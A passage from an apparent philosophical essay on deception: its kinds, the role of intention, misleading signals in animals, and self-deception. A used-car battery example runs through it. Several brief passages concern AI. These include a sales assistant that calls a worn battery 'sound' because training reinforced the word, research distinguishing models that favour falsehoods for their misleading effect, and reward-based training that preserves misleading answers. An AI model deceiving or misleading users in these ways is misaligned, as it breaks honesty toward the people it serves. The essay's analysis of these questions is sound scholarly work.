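| Loses a true belief (negative) | He distracts her until she forgets a mechanic's warning | He notices that she is forgetting the warning and doesn't remind her |
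| Fails to gain a true belief (negative) | He removes the battery page from the report | He doesn't mention the battery |

The difference between gaining a false belief and keeping one lies in what would have happened otherwise. When the seller tells the buyer that the battery is sound, she forms a belief she would not have formed without him. When she already believes it and he hurries her, she keeps a belief she would have lost, because with more time she would have asked and found out. When he sits silently while she signs, he does nothing to sustain her error, although he could easily have corrected it.

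We often cannot know what the buyer would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker test, which requires only that the target would have been more likely to lose the belief without the deceiver's action. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that the buyer would ask, and the seller's hurry reduced it to 5 per cent. He meets the weaker test, even though nobody can say whether he meets the stricter one.

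Carson and Mahon both accept that a deceiver can make someone keep a false belief, but their definitions differ on the seller who hurries a buyer who wrongly believes the battery is sound. Carson's definition counts this as deception if she would otherwise have asked about the battery. Mahon's apparently does not, because hurrying her gives her no evidence that the battery is sound. On Mahon's view, the seller exploits her mistake without deceiving her, though this may be just as wrong.

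Silence can sometimes be evidence too. Fallis holds in *Lying and omissions* that silence may even be a lie if listeners can construe it as a communication. If the seller has promised to mention every fault, the buyer will reasonably take the seller's silence about the battery to mean that the battery has no faults.

A half-truth combines a statement with an omission. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), in *Deception as a Bridging Concept in the Study of Disinformation*, give the example of Boris Johnson, who repeatedly claimed in the 2019 British election campaign that the government would build 40 new hospitals by 2030, without saying that it had funding for only six. Their definition of deception requires a prior intention to mislead and a result that matches it, so the omission alone is not enough. An investigator would also have to show that Johnson meant voters to think all 40 were funded,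 and that some of them did.

The National Research Council summarizes the eight types differently, as combinations of omission or commission, positive or negative, and intended or unintended. This leaves out the difference between gaining a belief and keeping one, and it appears to be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of Chisholm and Feehan's definition lists the eight types in the table and does not mention intention. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) translates the types into logic and treats intended deception separately. Heidenreich notes that each of its eight formulas exists with and without a clause for intention. Intention is therefore a further division, and including it would give sixteen types. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy for language models, similarly separates the means of deception, such as fabrication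 and omission, from whether the model is pursuing a goal.

### Hard cases

A true statement can deceive because the four conditions concern the belief that the target forms, not the speaker's words. Mary's true remark about Valentino's illness meets all four if John concludes that she has not seen Valentino. But listeners can draw many conclusions from one remark, and the speaker does not count as deceiving them about every false one. Heidenreich's estate agent truthfully says that the parquet shines brightly, so that the customer will think it is of high quality. If she also wrongly concludes that the owners are rich, he has deceived her only about the parquet, because he did not intend the belief about the owners.

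Pavel's truthful "to Pinsk" is a double bluff, which works only on a suspicious listener. If Trofim had trusted him, Trofim would have ended up with a true belief. In a triple bluff, Pavel is really going to Minsk, and he says "Pinsk" so that Trofim will suspect a double bluff and conclude that he is going to Pinsk after all. This would also fool a trusting Trofim, who would take Pavel at his word. Pavel would then have produced the false belief he intended, but not in the way he had planned. The standard conditions do not specify how the false belief must come about, so they count this as deception, which seems right.

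Sartre's prisoner, whose lie about the cemetery turned out to be true, probably did deceive his captors about his own beliefs. They searched the cemetery because they thought he believed what he told them, and he needed them to think so. According to Chisholm and Feehan, a liar normally tries to convince others, falsely, that he believes his own statement. The same could happen with the car. If a faulty sensor reports a good battery as worn out and the assistant tells the buyer it is sound, the buyer is right about the battery but wrongly thinks the assistant is being honest. Comparing the assistant's statements with the facts would not reveal this deception.

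Other people only want to keep someone from learning the truth, which may not count as deception. Suppose a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife will not read about a distant earthquake. Chisholm and Feehan call this negative deception by commission. Mahon objects that it leaves her ignorant, not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking that it is Riga. His objection is convincing if she never thinks about earthquakes, but less so if she reads the rest of the paper and concludes that there was no such news, because she then has a false belief based on evidence he gave her.

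Unlike Mahon, Chisholm and Feehan could also count Patton's five armies as deception even if the armies only left the German analysts uncertain, because the uncertainty would still have prevented a true belief.

The last hard case is a speaker who foresees that he will cause a false belief but speaks for another reason. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Carson imagines a witness to a murder who testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he is afraid that the defendant will kill him. The testimony protects him whether or not anyone believes it, so Carson calls the deception of others an unintended "side effect". But on Carson's own definition deception must be intended, so he should say that the witness lies and misleads the court but does not deceive it.

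Whether the witness intends to deceive the jurors depends on the details of the threat. If the defendant will take revenge only when convicted, the witness needs the jurors to believe the false testimony, so their false belief is part of the witness's plan.

Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, judges a similar case differently. In the film *Yes Man*, Carl has committed to saying yes to everything. When Alison suggests that they move in together, he says yes without wanting to, knowing that she will misunderstand. Krstić holds that Carl deceives her intentionally, though only "obliquely", because he accepts her false belief as a known consequence of keeping to his rule. This is the broad sense of "intentionally" in which the man at the pump poisons the household. If that sense is enough for deception, Carson's witness is also a deceiver, but if a deceiver must act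 in order to produce the false belief, neither he nor Carl is one. The narrower sense is clearer, and it does not excuse either of them, since people can be to blame for harm they only foresee.

### Whether deception requires intention

Cohen writes that "the vast majority of thinkers" consider intention necessary for deception, and Chadwick and Stanyer report that most social scientists also define deception as intentional. Both groups have exceptions. Chisholm and Feehan allow inadvertent deception, and Mechner's (2010) study of deceptive behaviour, *Anatomy of Deception*, includes both intentional and unintentional kinds.

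The main argument for Mahon and Carson's side is that a definition of deception that doesn't require intention covers too much. Steffi tells Paul, correctly, that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. If causing a false belief is enough, Steffi has deceived him by telling him the truth in good faith. By the same definition, even a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive people. English already has "mislead" for the broader idea, so we can restrict "deceive" to intentional cases and still have a word for the others.

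Alfred Mele argues from ordinary usage that deception need not be intentional. People say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car" when they mean only that they might be mistaken. To deceive someone, in this sense, is to cause them to be mistaken, on purpose or not. Krstić also rejects the intention requirement, but he finds this argument weak because Mele assumes that deceiving someone is the same as causing them to have a false belief, which is the point in dispute.

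Krstić's own argument is stronger. Intention matters in the standard definition partly because it separates deception from accident, but Krstić thinks that function can also separate them. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to enlarge their pupils. Modern research indicates that pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, which may be why men found the effect attractive. The women wanted to look beautiful and did not know that they were giving a false signal of interest. On Krstić's account, the men's error was still not an accident, because the practice worked by producing it. Krstić concludes that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, as with animals and plants, most of which cannot form intentions.

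Someone on Mahon's side could accept all of this and still deny that the women deceived anyone, because the women did not know there was anything to be wrong about. The example also depends on a particular explanation of why men like large pupils. If men simply find them beautiful, as they might blue eyes, they have no false belief. Still, Krstić has shown that some unintended misleading is not accidental and persists because it works. This is a good reason to give it its own name, functional deception, and not to group it with Steffi's ambiguous remark.

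Another argument against requiring intention comes from the law. In *Learning from Lawyers about Deception*, Shiffrin points out that legal rules often cover negligent deception, and argues that philosophers should study it too. Negligent deception may even be wrong where deliberate deception about the same information would be permissible. This is a good argument against studying only deliberate deceivers, but it does not show that careless and deliberate deceivers do the same thing. A seller who carelessly quotes the wrong battery figure may owe the buyer compensation whether or not we call his mistake deception. Shiffrin's approach also requires a way to distinguish negligence from mere misunderstanding, which depends on what people owe each other in a particular relationship.

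Much of this dispute is about the word "deception", since both sides can describe every case. But the distinction between deliberate and careless misleading matters in practice, because the two kinds of deceiver respond differently when something goes wrong. If the buyer finds the correct battery figure, a careless seller will probably apologise and fix the report, whereas a seller who misled deliberately has a reason to explain the figure away. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, between a falsehood that a model repeats because its training made it likely and one that it favours for its expected misleading effect. Using "deception" for both deliberate and unintended misleading would also merge Whaley's categories of deception and misrepresentation, which differ only in intention.

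### Belief, action or advantage

Whaley's requirement that deception be intentional does not specify what the deceiver must intend. A general who stirs up dust wants the enemy to believe in an army that isn't there, to move troops to meet it, and so to lose the battle elsewhere. If the enemy commander is fooled but retreats to a stronger position, the general has produced the belief he intended, but not the action or the advantage.

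Daniel and Herbig define deception as deliberate misrepresentation to gain a competitive advantage. This definition suits war, where planners rarely mislead an enemy just for the sake of misleading, but it excludes a doctor who gives a dying patient false hope out of kindness. It also fits badly with the magic tricks in Whaley's evidence, since a magician is not competing with the audience. Bell's view was closer to Daniel and Herbig's. He excluded self-deception partly on the ground that nobody designs it to gain an advantage.

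Other definitions focus on what the target does. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a war game in which a weak player wants its opponent not to attack. The player deceives the opponent if it intentionally causes the decision not to attack, the opponent falsely believes that the player is strong, and the player does not share that belief. Defining deception this way has a practical advantage for artificial agents, because researchers can observe a decision more easily than a belief.

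Taken literally, however, these conditions cover too much. Suppose the buyer has misread the battery display on her own and is hesitating only over the price. The seller, who knows that the battery is worn, takes 500 dollars off, and she buys the car. He has intentionally caused her decision, and she has a false belief about the battery that he does not share. But the discount had nothing to do with that belief. He may have deceived her by omission, if deception by omission is possible, but he did not deceive her by lowering the price.

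Whaley is best read as requiring the deceiver to intend the false belief, whether as an end or as a means. This covers generals, magicians and doctors who deceive out of kindness. In most deceptions the choice of reading makes no difference, because an agent who plans to gain an advantage through someone's false belief also intends that belief.

Whether a deceiver must intend a false belief, or only the result that belief helps bring about, matters when the plan doesn't include the belief. The Venetian women intended to attract admirers, but not to give anyone a false belief. An assistant that says "sound" only because training reinforced the word likewise intends a sale but not a false belief. If intending the sale is enough, the assistant deceives the buyer when the battery is worn and it has no belief that the battery is sound. If deception requires intending a false belief, the assistant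 only misleads her, even if it sells many cars this way.

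## Misleading others without meaning to

Under Whaley's classification, a seller misleads unintentionally if he misleads buyers without aiming to be misunderstood. This covers cases as different as a seller whose meter has failed and a seller who knows that his customers misunderstand him. In each case below, a buyer ends up believing that a worn battery is sound, but the sellers differ in what they believe, what they want and what they could have found out.

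| What happens | What the seller believes | What he wants | What he could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: a recently tested meter gives a wrong reading | The battery is sound | To inform the buyer | Nothing more, without unreasonable effort |
| Ambiguity: he says "61 per cent", meaning capacity, and she takes it for charge | The battery is worn | To inform the buyer | That the phrase has two meanings |
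| Carelessness: he reads out another car's report | The battery is sound | To inform the buyer | The true figure, if he had checked the number plate |
| Recklessness: he says "sound" without looking | Nothing either way | To make the sale | The true figure, if he had looked |
| Sincere relay: he repeats the previous owner's lie | The battery is sound | To inform the buyer | Perhaps the truth, if he had tested the battery |
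| Foreseen side effect: he cuts the battery line to fit a phone screen | The battery is worn, and some buyers will misunderstand | A report that fits the screen | He already knows |

Honest error and carelessness differ only in how easily the seller could have avoided the mistake. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if he skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one battery in ten of this age is worn out, a replacement costs 6,000 dollars and a reliable test costs 40. The expected loss is 600 dollars, so a seller who skips the test is careless. If only one battery in a thousand is worn out, the expected loss is 6 dollars, and he can reasonably skip the test. Marsili (2017) notes in *You don't say!* that even a sincere assertion can be improper, so a seller who believes what he says can still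 be at fault.

The ambiguous seller is right about the battery but wrong about how the buyer will understand him, so a better test would not help him. The seller who cuts the line to fit the screen isn't mistaken about anything, so someone who misleads without intending to can still be at fault.

One variety can also turn into another while the seller's words stay the same. Suppose his meter fails in January and a customer complains in March. Until March, his wrong readings are honest errors. If he then keeps using the meter because a new one is expensive, misleading customers is a foreseen side effect. If he keeps using it because the wrong readings help him sell cars, he is deceiving people.

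### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) is the best-known account of the reckless speaker. A liar has to pay attention to what he thinks is true, because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true as long as they serve his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about how God guided America's founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and is not trying to change anyone's mind about history.

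Frankfurt held that the bullshitter does try to deceive people about one thing, which is what he is up to. The reckless car seller, likewise, has deliberately deceived the buyer about having grounds for what he says. He has misled her about the battery too, but he did not need her to be wrong about that, and he would have been just as happy if it had turned out to be sound. So one sentence can produce two false beliefs that belong in different categories. (On the looser version of Carson's definition, he deceives her about both.)

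Recklessness also comes in degrees. A seller who thinks there is an even chance that the battery is sound has no belief either way. One who thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that it is worn out, and still calls it sound, is surely lying. It is hard to say where between these two cases lying begins, and a seller who avoids looking at the battery may not know whether he is lying.

### A lie passed on in good faith

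Suppose the car's previous owner forges a test certificate to show that the battery retains 92 per cent of its original capacity. A dealer takes the car in part exchange, believes the certificate and repeats the figure to the buyer. The previous owner has deceived the dealer, and the dealer has unintentionally misled the buyer.

Whether the owner has also deceived the buyer depends on what he intended. If he forged the certificate to help the dealer resell the car, he intended her to form the false belief through the dealer. Her belief then falls under two of Whaley's categories, because the owner deliberately deceived her and the dealer misled her without meaning to. But if the owner only wanted a better price from the dealer and never thought about later buyers, he did not intend her to believe anything. Then nobody has deceived her about the battery, even though her false belief resulted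 from the owner's lie to the dealer.

If the owner was counting on the dealer to repeat the figure, the owner still seems responsible for what the buyer believes, even though the dealer freely chose to repeat it. Criminal law takes a similar view of a poisoner who has an unsuspecting nurse deliver the dose.

Military deceptions often depend on people who pass on false information because they believe it. The papers that the British planted on a dead body off the Spanish coast suggested landings in Greece and Sardinia, when the real target was Sicily. German intelligence officers in Madrid obtained copies and sent them to Berlin as genuine. The British deceived Berlin through these officers, whose confidence made the papers more convincing.

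Someone who relays a false claim can add errors of his own. If the forged certificate gives the figure as 80 per cent and the dealer calls the battery "nearly new", the buyer may guess 95. The true figure is 61, so the forgery accounts for 19 points of her error and the dealer's loose paraphrase for the other 15. A dealer who starts to doubt the certificate but keeps quoting it is no longer sincere, and is reckless at best.

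An investigator who examined only the dealer would find an honest man with a false belief, just as if the testing laboratory had made a mistake. Similarly, the software assistant with the bad sensor would give the same answer, for the same internal reasons, whether the sensor had failed or the previous owner had tampered with it. To find out whether anyone deceived the buyer, the investigator has to trace the false figure back to its source.

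### Deception without a plan

In their 1982 book, Bell and Whaley define deception as the "advantageous distortion of perceived reality". They include the chameleon, although they point out that it does not think about changing colour. Yet Whaley's article of the same year requires an intent to manipulate, which excludes the chameleon. Heather Roff notes this requirement in her 2020 magazine article *AI Deception*.

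Natural selection can produce misleading traits without any designer, even when they give only a tiny advantage. Bell and Whaley cite an estimate that a trait with an advantage of 0.01 per cent will spread to half of a species in 5,000 generations. That looks far too fast. In the simplest model, such an advantage multiplies the odds of carrying the trait by 1.0001 in each generation, so a trait that starts in one animal in a thousand needs about 69,000 generations to reach half the species. That is still quick for evolution, so their point holds.

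Biologists have often defined deception by benefit instead of intention. Roff quotes Charles Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as "false communication to the benefit of the communicator". Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* fit this definition. Males of another genus, *Photinus*, look for females that answer their flashes. *Photuris* females imitate the answer and eat the males that come.

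Camouflage fits less well, because an animal that nobody notices has communicated nothing. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, distinguish between animals that predators fail to pick out from the background and animals that predators notice but mistake for something else. They describe an experiment in which researchers offered chicks twig-like caterpillars on a blank background, so the caterpillars could not blend in. Chicks that had met twigs before approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not. The experienced chicks had evidently seen the caterpillars and mistaken them for twigs.

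This is the difference between a mistaken target and an ignorant one, on which Mahon also disagreed with Chisholm and Feehan. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) make a similar distinction in *Deception as Mimicry*. If a bird already has something like the belief that there is no prey nearby, a moth that matches the bark deceives it by sustaining that false belief. If the bird has no such belief, the moth only hides. The distinction makes sense in principle, but it would be very hard to find out whether a given bird has the belief.

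### A misleading signal that pays

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used signalling games to state the benefit view mathematically. In these games, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a signal, and a receiver who knows only the signal chooses an action. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls a misleading signal deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver. Neither definition requires beliefs or intentions, so both can apply even to bacteria.

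Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, work through a game of this kind about an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A male hears a female's call and chooses where to mate. In each cell, the first number is her payoff and the second is his:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
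| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but a male who knew a female was one of these types would take her elsewhere. Suppose females have three calls. Terrestrial females give the first call seven times out of nine and the second otherwise. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always give the third call.

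A male who hears the first call is probably hearing a terrestrial female (7/9), but she may be amphibious (2/9). Dry land would yield him 7/9 × 10, or about 7.8 on average, and the beach yields 8, so he chooses the beach. He also chooses the beach after the second call, for the same reason, and he goes to the water after the third.

Suppose that an amphibious female gives the first call. Before hearing it, the male gave each type a probability of 1/3. Afterwards, he gives a probability of 2/9 to her being amphibious and 7/9 to her being terrestrial. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For her true type, that is log₂(2/3), or about −0.58 bits, which is negative because the call lowered the probability he gives to the truth. She gets 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got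 10.

This arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The females average 10, whereas they would average (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, if their calls always revealed their type. Their advantage depends on false calls being fairly common. If only 10 per cent were false, a male who heard the first call would be 90 per cent sure of a terrestrial female. He would then average 9 by choosing dry land, more than he would get on the beach, and the females would lose their advantage. False calls have to make up at least a fifth of the total for him to keep choosing the beach.

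However, no single false call has a higher payoff than a true one, because an amphibious female gets 10 whichever of the first two calls she gives. The females benefit from the mixture of calls, but they would also average 10 if both types used the same call, which would leave the male uncertain without misleading him. Fallis and Lewis reply that many of the game's other equilibria also contain misleading calls. This shows that misleading signals can persist, but not that selection would favour them over vague ones.

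In another of their games, the lie itself benefits the caller. With only two calls available at first, an amphibious female gets a payoff of 5 by calling like a terrestrial one and 2 by calling honestly. False calls therefore spread until every amphibious female makes them. The call then indicates only that the female is either amphibious or terrestrial, and it no longer misleads anyone. Real animals may face a related limit. Shrikes sometimes give false alarms to scare other shrikes away from food, but if these became common, selection should favour birds that ignore them, as The New York Times (2006) explained.

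### When benefit is not enough

An honest seller with a faulty meter may benefit from the error, but that does not make him a deceiver. Skyrms excludes a single lucky sale by requiring that senders use the signal systematically. Fallis and Lewis argue that his definition still counts some accidents as deception, because of how it measures benefit. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. She would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's measure. But another signal, which misleads nobody, would have earned her 12. Selection would gradually eliminate the misleading signal, so this kind of benefit cannot explain why the signal exists.

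In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different problem, which is that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative arrangements as deceptive. These arrangements can arise when a sender and a receiver have partly different interests and share a limited channel, because some inaccuracy may then be the best they can manage together.

Skyrms's definition of misleading may also be too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find it empty. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the ball is under the second, then by this definition you have been misled, even though you have learned that the third cup is empty.

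Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Awkwardly, a predatory firefly's answering flash may then not count as misleading. A male might start with a 50 per cent chance that no female is nearby, a 40 per cent chance of a mate and a 10 per cent chance of a predator. An answering flash rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 80 and 20 per cent. If a predator sent the flash, the probability of the truth has doubled, and the male is better informed than before. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that the predator does not deceive him. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, a later paper of theirs, proposes a new account of what signals mean, under which she does.

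Artiga and Paternotte's *Deception* (2017) defines deception without measuring benefits. On its definition, a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump blood. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, and sometimes when there is none, to draw rivals away from food. A monkey that raises the alarm because it mistakes a shadow for a predator also misinforms the others. But such calls exist because they usually carry correct warnings, so this one is an error rather than deception.

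This account also covers deception that does not benefit the deceiver, such as a white lie that leaves the liar worse off. Another example is Roff's imaginary robot butler, which says "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks. Fallis and Lewis can include some altruistic cases by counting benefits to the sender's relatives, as when a bird tricks its own young into safety, but this does not cover the butler.

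Their 2023 version covers the firefly case by adding the requirement that the receiver's state be false. A flash from a *Photinus* female normally puts the male into a state that represents a mate, and the predator's copy puts him into the same state when there is no mate. But somebody has to decide what the male's state represents. If it represents "a mate or a predator", it is true even when a predator produced the flash. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao try to make such decisions less arbitrary by deriving a signal's content from its function.

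The two approaches also treat the history of the flash differently. The first *Photuris* female to copy the flash did so by chance, so on Artiga and Paternotte's account her flash had no deceptive function yet. In their earlier paper, Fallis and Lewis counted her flash as misleading, because almost every such flash still came from a mate, but they did not count today's flash as misleading. Function seems the better guide here, because the question is why the flash has persisted.

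### Whether functional deception needs its own category

Suppose a hundred honest car dealers buy cheap battery meters, half of which read too high and half too low. The dealers with high readings sell more cars and open new branches, where they use the same model of meter. Those with low readings gradually go out of business. After ten years, most used cars are sold with an inflated battery reading, although every dealer trusts his meter. If an inspector replaced all the meters with another mixed batch, most cars would eventually be sold with inflated readings again.

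Each sale, viewed alone, is an honest error, but the pattern continues because it misleads people. To stop it, someone would have to change what the market rewards, since repairing one meter will not be enough. Training a program by rewarding successful answers could have the same effect.

Artiga and Paternotte put functional and intentional deception in one category, partly because observers often cannot tell them apart. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was around. With a single category, a biologist can call this deceptive without knowing what Yeroen was thinking. But the single category hides a difference that helps predict what a deceiver will do next. A swindler whose story fails can invent another, while the caterpillar went on looking like a twig even on a blank background.

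Functional deception, in the narrower sense of misleading that selection or training has preserved because it works, needs its own label. This label should be used alongside Whaley's categories of deliberate deception and unintended misleading, which depend on whether anyone meant to mislead. The firefly's flash is only functional, and a lie that a con man makes up on the spot is only deliberate. If he instead uses a story that his trade has passed down because it works to fool a victim, his deception is both functional and deliberate.

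## What self-deception is

Whaley's category of "self-induced" misperceptions suggests that the deceiver and the target can be the same agent.

Suppose the buyer of the used car has owned it for a month. The battery runs flat long before the distance the seller promised, and a mechanic has advised her to have it tested. She blames the cold weather, keeps putting off the test, and tells her friends that the battery is fine. If she is deceiving herself, she seems to be both deceiver and target.

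### Two paradoxes

This model leads to two puzzles, which Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls static and dynamic. The static puzzle is about the buyer's state of mind:

1. A deceiver believes, correctly, that what she gets the target to believe is false.
2. The target comes to believe it.
3. In self-deception, the deceiver and the target are the same person.
4. So the buyer believes that the battery is worn out and also believes that it is sound.
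5. Nobody can believe a thing and its opposite at the same time.
6. So nobody can deceive herself.

The fifth step is doubtful as it stands, because people can hold two beliefs without putting them together. In a commentary printed with Mele's article, Stephanie Brown and Douglas Kenrick describe someone who is sure at a medical check-up that alcohol is poison, and just as sure in the pub later that day that a little does him good. But it seems impossible to think, in full awareness, "the battery is worn out and it is sound". The static puzzle therefore needs the further premise that the self-deceiver is aware of both beliefs.

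The dynamic puzzle is about how she could bring the false belief about:

1. Deceiving is intentional.
2. People who do something intentionally know what they are doing.
3. So the buyer knows that she is trying to give herself a false belief.
4. A plan to deceive fails if the target knows about it.
5. So her plan fails.

Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, sees this as an improbability rather than a real contradiction, since a conscious plan to deceive oneself might occasionally work. José Luis Bermúdez, another of Mele's commentators, rejects the second step. He points out that a person can act on an intention without having it in mind at the time, and only an intention she has in mind would spoil the plan.

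A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Most think that it is common and that the model is wrong, but they disagree about where.

### A divided mind

In the 1980s, Donald Davidson kept both the contradictory beliefs and the intention, but put a boundary between the beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the unwelcome belief is part of what causes the welcome one. The buyer thinks that the battery is worn out, which upsets her, so she sets about acquiring a happier belief. She would have no reason to do this if she did not recognise the bad news. The boundary stops her from considering the two beliefs together. David Pears went further and treated the deceiving part of the mind as a separate centre of agency.

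Both versions have a difficulty. If the deceiving part has enough beliefs and skill to carry out a plan, one agent is deceiving another inside the same head, and it is unclear why this counts as the buyer deceiving *herself*. If there is only a barrier between two beliefs, it is unclear what carries out the plan. Critics also complain that philosophers invented these divisions just to solve the puzzle.

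Defenders reply that ordinary minds are divided in harmless ways. Bermúdez notes that the limits of memory prevent anyone from checking each belief against all the others. Some psychologists also report that people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, although others doubt that this research applies to self-deception. Bermúdez's point answers the static puzzle well but helps less with the dynamic one, because failing to compare two beliefs is different from having a hidden plan to keep them apart.

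### Deceiving a later self

Both puzzles disappear if a person acts now to deceive his later self. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who enjoys forging entries in his friends' diaries. One day Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class. He knows this is false and counts on forgetting that it is. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike never holds contradictory beliefs, and by the time his plan works he no longer remembers it.

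Such plans do not always depend on forgetting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an atheist who decides that believing in God is the best bet and tries to make herself believe. If she succeeds, she may remember that she set out to acquire the belief and conclude that God led her to the truth in an unusual way.

This solution explains few cases of self-deception, because few are like Ike's. An author who reads a damaging referee report and decides within minutes that the referee misunderstood has had no time to forget anything. Robert Audi, also commenting on Mele, denies that Ike is self-deceived at all. Ike caused his own deception, but once he has forgotten the trick, he believes the diary as calmly as anyone believes a good record and has nothing to avoid thinking about.

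Christian Perring, another commentator, offers a more ordinary case of deliberate self-deception. A friend tells Sam he has seen Sam's wife out with another man. Sam says to himself, "I am not going to think about this", turns on the television, drinks a few beers, and does not think about it again for weeks. He avoids the evidence on purpose, but he does so to stay calm, and not thinking about his wife calms him whether or not he ends up believing she is faithful. His false belief is therefore at most a side effect he foresees.

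Mele makes the same distinction with Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of the two of them playing because they comfort her, and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, wrongly, that he loved her more than anyone else. Beth chooses what to look at, but not in order to acquire that belief.

### Desire without a plan

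Mele concludes that ordinary self-deception does not require an intention to deceive. Writers call this a motivationalist or "deflationary" account, because it explains self-deception by the same biases that affect other beliefs. In 1997 he proposed four conditions that are together sufficient for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. Her motives bias the way she treats the relevant evidence.
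3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal, "nondeviant" way.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

He does not think the fourth is always necessary, because someone might search for evidence so selectively that what she finds supports her false belief.

The buyer could meet these conditions in several ways. She can explain away bad news, for example by blaming the weather for the car's short range. She can interpret bad news as good news, and decide that the seller ignores her calls because he is busy selling excellent cars. She can think about something else whenever the subject comes up. She can also read dozens of posts about batteries in winter but never book a 40-dollar test. She can do all this without ever believing that the battery is worn out, which avoids the static puzzle, and without planning to deceive herself, which avoids the dynamic one.

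Mele's best evidence that motives can have this effect is a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and went slightly the other way. Fear probably explains why the women who consumed a lot were less convinced. Those without symptoms could have doubted the article without bias, because their own health was some evidence against it. But their health would also have been evidence against a version that described the danger as modest, and heavy consumers who read that version were as convinced as light ones. There is no sign that the women who doubted the article had first believed it and then talked themselves out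 of it.

But desire does not always have this effect. People who want to win the lottery do not usually believe they have won. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem. He argues that only an intention to acquire the belief can explain why a desire biases someone in one case and not in another.

Mele answers that people weigh the consequences of being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its maker does not exploit farmers. He would hate to give it up needlessly, but would lose little by eating it without knowing that the maker exploits farmers, so he demands strong evidence before he believes that it does. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, that mistake could ruin his credibility, so he would take the same evidence more seriously, even though his hope was just as strong.

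Suppose Josh would lose 9 units by wrongly believing the maker guilty and 1 unit by wrongly believing it innocent. If the probability of guilt is q, his expected loss is 9(1 − q) from believing it guilty and q from believing it innocent. Believing it guilty has the lower expected loss only if q is above 0.9. If the fair-trade job raises the loss from wrongly believing it innocent to 81, the threshold falls to 0.1.

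The same reasoning can explain why people sometimes deceive themselves into believing things they do not want to be true, which philosophers call "twisted" self-deception. A jealous husband may fear being made a fool of far more than accusing his wife unfairly. He then believes, on thin evidence, that she is having an affair, although he does not want this to be true.

But a threshold like Josh's is a sensible rule for deciding what to do. He could think the maker is 70 per cent likely to be guilty and go on eating the chocolate without being wrong about anything. He deceives himself only if what he stands to lose also influences what he looks up and how he interprets it, so that he ends up thinking the maker is probably innocent.

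Bermúdez also replies that a person may have the desire and face the right costs without deceiving himself. Mele finds a similar gap in the rival view. For example, an author deceives himself that a journal was wrong to reject his paper, though he had not deceived himself earlier that the paper was ready to send. If the difference is that he formed a hidden intention only the second time, something must explain why he formed it then, and that might explain the bias without the intention. Mele seems right about this. Neither side can yet predict when people will deceive themselves, so selectivity is a poor reason to prefer one account to the other.

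### Whether Mele's conditions are enough

Audi offers a counterexample to Mele's four conditions. A man wants to believe that mechanical failure caused a plane crash, so he looks for people who agree. One person he finds, Eva, thinks it was a bomb and convinces him with a good argument. The cause was in fact mechanical failure, as most of his evidence suggested. His biased search has led him to a false belief against the weight of his evidence, but he seems mistaken rather than self-deceived. Mele could reply that the search did not cause the belief in a "nondeviant" way, since the bias favoured the opposite conclusion. But he does not define "nondeviant", so this reply is hard to assess.

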